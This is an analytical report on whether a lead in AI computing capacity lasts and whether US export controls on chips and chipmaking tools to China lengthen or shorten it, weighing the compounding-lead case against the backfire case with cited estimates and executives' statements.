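# Compute Advantages and Export Controls as Sources of a Lasting AI Lead

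## What a compute lead is and what export controls restrict

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialized chips, installed by the tens of thousands in large data centers. A company or country with far more of these chips than its rivals has a compute lead, and since 2022 the United States has tried to protect its lead by restricting sales of the best chips to China. The policy relies on chips being easier to control than algorithms, which a rival can pick up from a published paper, a former employee or the outputs of a finished model. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes compute as much easier for governments to control than know-how because it is physical and has a narrow supply chain.

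Suppose a rival knew every method the leader uses but had a tenth of its chips. Serious estimates of how far behind it would be, and for how long, range from a few months to a gap that keeps growing. They differ partly because of real disagreement and partly because they measure different things.

### How analysts count compute

Compute is commonly measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a given mix of AI chips. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

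The figure comes from specification sheets and covers only arithmetic, leaving out memory, networking and software, any of which can determine how fast a chip works in practice. A chip sits idle while it waits for data, so its speed also depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between its memory and its compute units. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls operations "only half the story" for this reason. Nvidia's B300, by Epoch AI's figures, performs almost seven times as many 4-bit operations per second as the Ascend 950DT from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, but has only twice its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's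 data-center chips has doubled every 1.43 years, and their memory bandwidth only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

Networking matters because a large training run spreads over tens of thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. A thousand H100s count as the same number of H100e whether they are in one hall or scattered across ten cities, but they are far better suited to training one large model when they are together. Even within a hall, a chip in Nvidia's current 72-chip rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to other chips in its rack but only about 100 to chips outside it. The effect of software is harder to quantify. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, failed to finish the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. H100e totals therefore probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do.

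Developers use compute mainly for training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model. A training run can occupy a large cluster for months, while inference happens when, for instance, a chatbot writes a reply. Developers also use some compute for experiments on new methods. Much the same chips can serve all of these purposes, so the rival in the opening example could put nearly all its compute into one training run and match a model on which the leader used a tenth of its capacity. The rival would then have little left for customers or experiments.

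A developer also doesn't need to own the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

A compute stock is all the working chips an actor has at a given time, as distinct from the chips it adds each year. The industry is growing so fast that a year's additions can be as large as the existing stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock in May 2026 at around 20 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million over the whole of 2026. Chips probably last three to six years, according to Epoch AI, but growth makes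 old stock unimportant well before the chips fail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that global AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If two countries began with equal stocks and one stopped adding chips while the other grew at that rate, the first would have about a tenth of the second's stock after two years, even if none of its chips failed.

Developers also improve their algorithmic efficiency, meaning they need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given level halves about every eight months, so a run that took 8,000 chips in January would take 4,000 by September. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A developer that triples its chips over sixteen months while its algorithmic efficiency quadruples ends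 with twelve times the effective compute it started with.

The opening question has two parts: how long the rival takes to reach the leader's present level, and whether it ever catches up with the leader. If the rival's stock stayed fixed, better methods alone would bring it to the leader's present level in about 27 months (a factor of ten is a little over three halvings), and sooner if it kept buying chips. But the leader uses the same methods, so its effective compute rises by the same factor, and if both stocks grow at the same rate it keeps ten times as much throughout. The rival then reaches each milestone after a delay and never catches up. This arithmetic rests on two uncertain assumptions, that capability depends on effective compute alone and that the efficiency trend holds.

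### Why a temporary lead might matter more in a takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before, usually because AI systems do much of the AI research. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems. A lead of a few months could then become a large gap in capabilities. If a leader is six months ahead when its systems begin to make research five times as fast (an illustrative figure, not a forecast), it makes two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace before the rival's research starts to accelerate. The leader needs chips both to train such systems and to run them as researchers. A rival that reached the same threshold with a tenth of the chips could run roughly a tenth as many. On this view, a temporary lead could have lasting effects if, before losing it, the leader did something a latecomer could not undo.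 The argument is much weaker if takeoff is gradual, or if each discovery leaks to the rival within weeks.

### The supply chain, from design to electricity

Few companies can do any given step in making an AI chip, starting with design. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share.

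The three American companies design chips but leave fabrication, the printing of circuits onto silicon wafers, to others. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. It held 72.5% of the market for contract chipmaking of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC also has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the advanced processes that AI chips need, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

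High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, sits beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate HBM production. Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring, and TSMC controls this step too.

The scarcest step in the supply chain limits how many chips can be made, and that step changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory, which it projects will stay short through 2027. Processor wafers were less of a problem because the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, and could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. They had little room to do the same with memory,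 since they were already taking nearly the whole supply by late 2025.

All of these factories depend on chipmaking tools, most importantly lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser features. American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron lead in most of the other tools, including those for etching, deposition and inspection.

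Finished chips go into data centers. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The estimate includes chips that China makes itself. The last step is supplying power. An AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling need electricity too. No single company dominates this step, and the United States has no clear advantage in it, because China generates more electricity than any other country and Egan lists energy supply and permitting among the main limits on American construction.

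### Chip controls and tool controls

American export controls act on this chain in two ways. One is to restrict exports of finished AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, classifies chips by total processing performance, defined as operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers. Some rules also consider memory bandwidth. Under a rule that BIS (2026) issued in January, chips below a limit on both measures, such as Nvidia's H200, can qualify for case-by-case review for sale to China. Officials previously reviewed such sales with a presumption of refusing the license. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the recent loosening of controls cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

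These controls immediately affect how many chips a rival can add, and soon affect its total stock, but they don't remove the chips it already has. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if no American AI chips reached China, legally or by smuggling. The ratio would fall below four if Washington approved sales of just one powerful Nvidia model, the B30A.

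A ban on shipping chips still allows companies to rent them abroad, which is called remote access. Under a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The restriction also covers companies from the other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is low, equivalent to about 750 H100s by TechCrunch's conversion (cited in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires a license before a foundry or packaging firm can transfer certain advanced chips made to the designs of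 a company that lacks approved or authorized status (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Without such a requirement, a Chinese firm could design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it.

Controls on chipmaking tools, and the related controls on components, restrict a rival's future chip production. According to Egan, they began as early as 2019, three years before the chip controls. Epoch AI projects that without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC, China's leading foundry, will be unable to print transistors more densely than a 5-nanometer-class process allows until at least the end of the decade. The restriction on foreign HBM also limits future production, but with a lag, because Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks before the controls of December 2024 took effect. That is enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI expects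 it to run out in 2026. After that, China's chip output will depend on the memory it can make or smuggle.

A government can restrict chips and chipmaking tools independently. It could let a rival buy finished chips but not the tools to make them, which would increase the rival's stock of chips now and keep its factories behind. It could also do the reverse.

### Three questions that often run together

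Three questions need separate evidence: whether more compute gives a lead in AI, whether that lead lasts, and whether export controls make it last longer. Egan answers all three within a few sentences, arguing that the country with the most compute can train the best systems and run the most experiments, that these advantages are likely to start a self-reinforcing cycle, and that the gap should widen as chip controls hinder China.

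One can accept the first claim and doubt the second. DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance. Compute may well have helped OpenAI get there first, but four months is a short lead. In Egan's reading, a follower can reproduce a known result with far fewer resources than the pioneer needed. That explains the short delay but doesn't show that a follower could ever take the lead.

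A yes to the second question does not settle the third either. An American lead might last because American companies have more capital and buy more chips, regardless of the controls. The controls could lengthen the lead by keeping chips from China, or shorten it by giving China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, as Egan also suggests. Measuring their effect would require comparing the actual gap with the gap that would have existed without them, which nobody can observe. Evidence that China has fewer chips, or that it has built a strong model, is therefore not enough to show whether the controls have worked.

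## The case that a compute lead lasts and grows

Egan makes the argument for a self-reinforcing compute lead in a few sentences. A fuller version is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models. It claims that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a related argument in *Why America Wins* (2025), and analysts at two American think tanks defend parts of it. Put together, their strongest case has five premises:

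1. Compute is the scarcest input to AI progress.
2. Methods leak to rivals, but chips do not.
3. Finding better methods itself takes compute.
4. AI systems that do research run on compute.
5. Rivals cannot make enough chips of their own in time.

If all five hold, the side with more chips finds better methods sooner, uses them to build AI systems that are better at research, and stays ahead because its rivals cannot get the chips to do the same.

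### How the argument works

Anthropic grants that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but holds that none of this helps a developer without enough chips. It says that most past gains in capability came simply from using more compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says he thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which would leave compute as the only basis of the American edge.

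Methods matter too, but they leak through papers, finished models and departing staff. A government could tighten security, but the AI Futures Project thinks many researchers would quit if it went as far as isolating them on a military base. Chips don't spread as methods do, because a rival that knows exactly how a chip works still has to manufacture it. So if everyone ends up with roughly the same methods, they will differ mainly in how many chips they have.

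A method that both sides adopt raises their effective compute by the same factor, so it would preserve a lead without making it grow. For the lead to grow, the leader needs better methods as well as more chips. Anthropic expects this to happen because developers find methods by running experiments, and more chips allow more experiments. It therefore calls algorithmic improvements a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it. If the leader's methods became twice as efficient as the rival's, a tenfold lead in chips would become a twentyfold lead in effective compute.

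This argument is in some tension with the claim that methods leak. If every discovery reached the rival within days, the leader would have almost no algorithmic advantage to build on. The argument still holds if leaks take long enough that the rival is always using older methods. A fixed delay also puts the rival further behind as research speeds up.

Anthropic expects research to speed up as AI systems do more of it and help build their successors. Each copy of a model needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. The AI Futures Project thinks the need for chips to test ideas would limit the gains. In its model, a research workforce a thousand times larger makes progress only 25 times faster. For the same reason, it dismisses the idea that China could win through talent. Even two to four times as many good researchers would make little difference if they had to wait for compute.

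The last premise concerns Chinese manufacturing. McGuire compared the published product plans of Nvidia and Huawei and assumed, generously, that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Those chips would have only about 4 percent of the total processing performance of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, the same figures that Anthropic cites. If Huawei made half as many chips, still at the high end of public estimates, the figures would be under 3 percent and then 1 percent. These percentages compare the two companies' annual production. They leave out the foreign chips that Chinese developers buy, smuggle or rent, so they greatly understate the compute that China can use.

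The AI Futures Project expects the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, and does not think China can build a fully domestic chip supply chain before 2030. It thinks strict controls on chipmaking tools and components could delay that until 2035 or even 2040. But it concedes that China would be in a strong position if the takeoff came in the 2030s instead.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic puts the current American lead at several months or more. It expects transformative AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028, and says the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by then. It describes two hypothetical outcomes but gives no calculation for the 12-to-24-month estimate.

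In one scenario, Washington tightens export controls and stops Chinese developers from smuggling chips or renting them abroad. It also restricts distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a better one. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. Most of the world relies on American AI. The lead attracts allies and talented researchers, who extend it, and gives Washington more leverage in negotiating with Beijing on AI safety.

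In the other scenario, the United States leaves these routes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys its models faster in its economy, armed forces and hacking operations. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI services abroad from data centers full of older chips, which China can spare because it has American chips at home. American models are still better, but not by enough to matter much.

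Chinese chipmaking is weak in both scenarios. The scenarios differ mainly in how much Chinese developers can get from American chips and models, so Anthropic's forecast depends heavily on enforcement. The US government has since acted on one of Anthropic's requests, with the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### Where the supporters disagree

The AI Futures Project describes a much smaller lead. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, stealing American methods and finished models but never fully catching up. The project estimates that the United States has about five times as much compute as China, but expects China to pool most of its compute in one national project while American compute stays divided among companies.

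Much of the apparent disagreement with Anthropic comes from different assumptions. The AI Futures Project's estimate of three to six months assumes that the United States continues to enforce its controls poorly. This is close to Anthropic's second scenario, where the two forecasts nearly agree. Like Anthropic, the AI Futures Project expects strict enforcement to produce a strong lead, which it expects to last to 2035 and beyond. Without strict enforcement, it expects a slight lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030.

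Anthropic and the AI Futures Project differ more over the purpose of a lead. Anthropic wants democracies to set the rules for AI, and argues that a comfortable lead would relieve the pressure on developers to skip safety work. The AI Futures Project worries most about misalignment, the danger that advanced AI systems will pursue goals their developers never intended. It would prefer that the two countries stop racing and agree on a framework for developing AI responsibly. It addresses its case for chip controls to readers who care mainly about which country wins.

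*Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes judging export controls by the compute gap between the United States and China. Harithas says analysts alternate between praising the controls and dismissing them because there is no agreed measure of success. He projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. The gap in computing power would be wider than the gap in chip counts because the American chips are faster.

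Harithas also warns that national totals can mislead, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the American leaders. By his estimate, it could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But if current trends continue, a single leading model will need millions of chips by 2030, and China could no longer rely on a mix of smuggled, modified and homemade chips. He therefore expects a compute advantage to become decisive later than the AI Futures Project does.

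Harithas cautions against planning only for the short term. While the United States celebrates early results, China could pool its chips, hide its progress, and look for a way around the technology it cannot buy. In the 1980s IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography because optical methods seemed close to their limits, but engineers kept improving them. China might likewise find another route to advanced chips, or develop algorithms that need far fewer of them. Harithas thinks Washington might not learn of such a breakthrough until one or two years later.

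The compute gap shows who has more chips, but it is a poor measure of what export controls achieve, because it would also widen if American companies bought more chips. Harithas treats export controls and American industrial policy as two halves of one strategy, and the gap can at best measure their combined effect.

### Anthropic's interest in the argument

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and accuses them of using fraudulent accounts to copy American models at a fraction of the cost. It also depends on the chips in question, most of which it rents. Because memory is in short supply, more chips for China could mean fewer for American developers. Its paper recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government support for American AI exports, all of which would probably help its business.

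This is a reason to give little weight to the figure of 12 to 24 months until someone shows how to derive it, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The AI Futures Project, which would rather see the race end, has a similar view of the importance of chips.

### What Chinese executives say about chips

Statements from China seem to offer better evidence, since they come from the other side. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the impact of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". At a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said American developers put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, while his side used most of its own just to meet delivery requirements. He guessed that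 a Chinese company had a 20 percent chance of leading the field in three to five years, and called that very optimistic. His remarks appear in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), an abridged and translated transcript.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November 2026 that Washington's restriction on remote access would probably slow development of the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that 2027 and 2028 might be the tightest years for compute in China, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*.

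Lin's account of research losing out to customers is close to what the compounding argument predicts. But news reports made the January summit sound gloomier, and more concerned with chips, than the transcript does. Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US* reported Lin's 20 percent as "less than 20%" and listed Yao Shunyu, who leads Tencent's AI research, among those who shared his caution. In ChinaTalk's transcript, Yao calls the probability of a Chinese company leading "quite high". He names lithography as a bottleneck, but suggests that the core problem may be a shortage of people willing to take risks on new ideas. *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (Deng, 2026) reports that he was still dismissing worries about falling behind in June. Tang Jie, the founder of the developer Zhipu, did say that the gap with the United States might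 be widening. His reason, in the transcript, was that American companies keep most of their models closed, so China's success with open models makes its position look better than it is.

The speakers also had reasons to stress or play down the shortage. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) quoted an analyst who suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200. But Tang had a reason to sound confident, because Zhipu had listed its shares that same week, and this makes his caution somewhat more credible. Lau spoke on the day Tencent reported revenue below forecasts, so he may have welcomed an outside obstacle as an explanation, though a colleague said on the same call that the rule would not substantially hurt cloud revenue. Wu, whose company designs its own AI chips, also said that domestic computing power was "developing faster than we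 expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

A shortage can also have causes other than export controls. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* cites a UBS estimate that China's leading internet companies made about $57 billion in capital investments in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American peers. Companies with smaller budgets buy fewer chips, although McGuire thinks the Chinese companies spend little because they cannot get the chips. Some of the chips in China are also in the wrong place or of the wrong type. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said in November that surplus and shortage exist at the same time, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026).

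The statements are fairly good evidence that leading Chinese developers are short of advanced chips now, but much weaker evidence that the shortage will last. Wu himself expects Alibaba to expand its supply of domestic chips after 2028.

### What would have to be true

Each premise needs a different test. Whether compute is the scarcest input depends on the size of the compute gap, especially between the largest single projects, and on how many months of lead it gives. The claim that chips do not leak depends on how much restricted compute China gets through smuggling and rental. If efficient algorithms let a developer with few chips keep up, finding good methods takes less compute than Anthropic supposes. The value of chips for automated research depends on how much faster AI researchers progress with more compute.

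Whether rivals can make enough chips in time depends partly on how long China needs to build a supply chain without foreign tools, how soon the controls take effect, and whether there is a short period around takeoff when having more compute matters most.

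## The case that a compute lead fades, and that controls hasten it

Critics of the compounding argument say that a compute lead loses its value as methods improve, and that controls speed this up by pushing China to build its own versions of what it can no longer buy. They rarely deny that chips matter. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), for example, calls it outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint, but accepts that export controls limit how much compute Chinese companies have.

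As the compute needed for a given capability falls, a country without enough chips to match today's best model will have enough later, so denying it chips delays the capability but cannot prevent it. Chatham House adds that much of developers' progress now comes from better algorithms and more efficient ways of running trained models. The leader benefits from these gains too, so they matter most for uses where improving a model beyond a certain level adds little.

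### How controls could backfire

Under the backfire argument, scarcity even makes China's AI industry stronger than it would otherwise have been. One reason is that engineers with few chips learn to use them efficiently. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese developers than at American ones, largely out of necessity. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, pointed to their heavy use of mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a model for each piece of text. DeepSeek has also developed a form of attention, the step in which a model relates the parts of a text to one another, that needs less computation, and other Chinese developers have adopted it. Alibaba and Moonshot AI compress their models by storing numbers in only four bits. But Chinese developers publish many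 of these methods, and American companies with more chips can use them too, so the methods narrow the gap only as long as the Americans are slower to adopt them.

Controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers. By Chan's figures, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy slower chips with unfamiliar software. Once Washington restricted Nvidia's best products, Huawei and smaller designers such as Cambricon could sell to companies that would otherwise have ignored them. The revenue pays for new designs. Customers also find faults and adapt their software, which makes the next Chinese chip easier to use. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's chips, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The opportunity has also attracted investors. Moore Threads, a chip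 designer founded by a former Nvidia executive, raised 8 billion yuan ($1.13 billion) in its Shanghai listing, and its shares rose 500 percent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

American companies lose the same revenue. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, puts the cost of disrupting the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, without showing a calculation, and predicts years of damage to research budgets at Nvidia, ASML and other suppliers. At Nvidia, at least, the damage is hard to see. AP reported that the company expected about $91 billion in revenue for May to July 2026, not counting any data-center chips sold to China.

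Scarcity may also encourage developers to release their models openly, so that anyone can download and run them. A developer with too few chips to serve its customers can let them run its models on their own hardware. Users who have downloaded a model also keep it when a foreign government changes its rules. Other developers can improve open models too. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official releases of American and Chinese open models with 1,792 versions that other developers had modified. In every size class, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, with the largest gains among small models. Picking the best of so many attempts somewhat overstates how good the modified versions are.

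The Cairo Review essay also warns that if Beijing came to believe American companies were about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. That could cut the United States off from most of its new chips. The essay presents this as a risk rather than a forecast, and says that officials in Beijing have probably not thought through the idea of a decisive AI lead.

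### Evidence from code and research papers

Jin and colleagues also tried to measure how Chinese developers responded to American policy. They counted forks, which are copies that developers make of a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub, in the weeks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and three rounds of export controls, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The researchers compared these projects with ones unrelated to language models, to separate interest in AI from general changes in activity on the site.

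Jin and colleagues used a crude method to infer the country from the time of day, counting every fork in 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese and the rest as American. The Chinese group must therefore include many developers in Europe and elsewhere in Asia. A rise spread evenly over the day would be three times as large in the Chinese group as in the American one. The measured rise was about twelve times as large, so the unequal hours probably don't explain all of the difference.

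Other events could explain some of the rest. DeepSeek released its V3 model within weeks of the December 2024 controls, and a popular new model attracts forks with or without export controls. The CHIPS Act mainly supported American industry. Forks are also an indirect measure of the backfire effect, because a Chinese developer who copies an American open model adds to the count. They show what developers want to use, but not why Alibaba or DeepSeek released their models. Beijing was encouraging open and collaborative development as early as 2015, long before the chip controls.

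The evidence on frugality has a different weakness. Jin and colleagues report that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted their emphasis, relative to Americans, toward topics such as compressing models and running them on small devices. But they compared the number of papers on these topics, not the share of each country's papers. Chinese AI research grew faster than American AI research overall, so the difference in numbers could have widened even if Chinese researchers' interests had stayed the same. Jin and colleagues claim only that the controls and these trends are associated, and their data don't show that the controls caused the trends.

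### Nvidia's case for selling to China

The best-known advocate of the backfire argument is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In his prepared remarks to House lawmakers on 1 December 2026, published in *'I take full responsibility'*, he said that restricting American suppliers can give Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and develop competing standards. He compared AI to 5G telecommunications, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead in equipment that the world depends on. If other countries build on American chips instead, he argued, American AI companies reach more users and Washington has more say over who gets the most advanced technology. He also said that national security must set the limits on sales, and that Americans should get the best chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else.

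The Trump administration accepted a version of this argument when it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), officials saw the decision as a compromise between selling China Nvidia's newest chips and selling it none at all, which they believed would help Huawei.

Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, roughly the reverse of Anthropic's. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Republican Senator John Kennedy said in December 2025 that he did not consider Huang an objective source on the question, Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

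Some of Huang's claims are also hard to believe. In May 2026 he said China has "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. But executives at Alibaba and Tencent have described a shortage, and prices support their account. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, according to a source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Huang's claim also weakens his case, because Nvidia could not sell much to a country that already had all the chips it needed.

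Chan, who does not work for a chipmaker, also expects controls to speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run, so the argument about a protected market doesn't depend on Huang's word. Nvidia has become more cautious. On 30 November 2026 it said it was confident that Congress and the administration would set appropriate limits on which chips go to countries of concern, and how many. It also backed legislation to support the new remote-access rule, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Congress was investigating at the time whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally, so the company had good reason to sound cooperative.

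### What would have happened without controls

The American export controls of 2022 cannot explain all of China's progress in chipmaking, because China's policy of building its own chip industry is much older. Chan traces that policy to the founding of two large foundries, Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000. In 2014, Beijing set a goal of leading every major segment of the chip industry by 2030.

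But those plans had left Nvidia with nearly the whole Chinese market for AI chips. Subsidies can pay for factories, but they don't make companies choose a worse product. Chan thinks American restrictions greatly sped up an existing effort. He includes those of the first Trump administration, which stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. Beijing was thus already responding to American pressure in the years just before 2022, so those years are a poor guide to what China would have done without it.

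Beijing has also kept out Nvidia chips that Washington allows. In November 2025, sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities had ordered new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them (*US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China*, 2025). A year later, CNA reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s that Washington had licensed, according to EconoTimes.

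This is a problem for Huang's argument, because if Beijing protects Huawei's market anyway, lifting American controls would not give that market back to Nvidia. CNA also cites a report that Chinese officials were willing to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference. That policy would let China import the chips it finds hardest to replace and keep much of the remaining demand for its own industry. American sales would then add to China's compute but do little to hold Huawei back.

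Beijing's push for domestic chips could also be a result of the controls. A country that has lost access to one Nvidia product after another has good reason not to rely on the next one, even if Washington permits it. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market before the controls suggests that any earlier effort to steer buyers toward domestic chips had little effect. If fear of being cut off drives the present policy, the controls did help create Huawei's protected market, and lifting them now might not undo it.

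Sales of Chinese chips have risen. Chan cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, with Huawei accounting for about half of those sales. Estimates vary widely. According to AP, the brokerage Bernstein put Huawei's share alone at about 40 percent in 2025 and expected it to reach about 50 percent in 2026, while Nvidia's fell from about 40 percent to 8 percent. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research who put Nvidia's 2025 share at 55 percent. By all these estimates, Nvidia has lost much of its former share.

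Domestic chipmakers can gain market share in China while the country's total supply of compute shrinks. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would have bought 100 units of computing power, 90 from Nvidia and 10 from domestic suppliers. If controls cut Nvidia's sales to 20 and domestic sales double to 20, the domestic share rises from 10 to 50 percent, but the total falls from 100 to 40. Chinese AI developers are then much worse off, even though Chinese chipmakers have gained. The argument that controls backfire then depends on whether those chipmakers grow fast enough to make up the loss.

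A guaranteed market helps Chinese chipmakers only if they can increase production. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity in November 2026, and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC cannot fill more orders until it expands, and controls on chipmaking tools make expansion harder. These controls limit how many products Huawei can make to meet the extra demand that chip restrictions create. The backfire argument is therefore much stronger against banning chip sales while still selling tools than against restricting both.

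Chan expects controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but perhaps speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. The Cairo Review essay also predicts that the pressure on Chinese developers will ease as domestic supply grows. It says that some supporters of controls now admit that a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear, by which time China's chip industry would have made great progress. If controls slow Chinese AI at first but speed up Chinese chipmaking later, whether they help or hurt the American lead depends on when the most important advances in AI happen.

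### Adoption instead of the best model

Chan also questions whether having the best model is the right goal. He thinks Chinese policymakers want AI to raise productivity in industries such as manufacturing and health care, and are not aiming for AGI. He says the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and a race to AGI mattered. But he thinks China is running several other races, including one to get AI adopted widely and another to build it into physical products. A country could trail by several months in model quality and still gain more from AI if its companies used it better.

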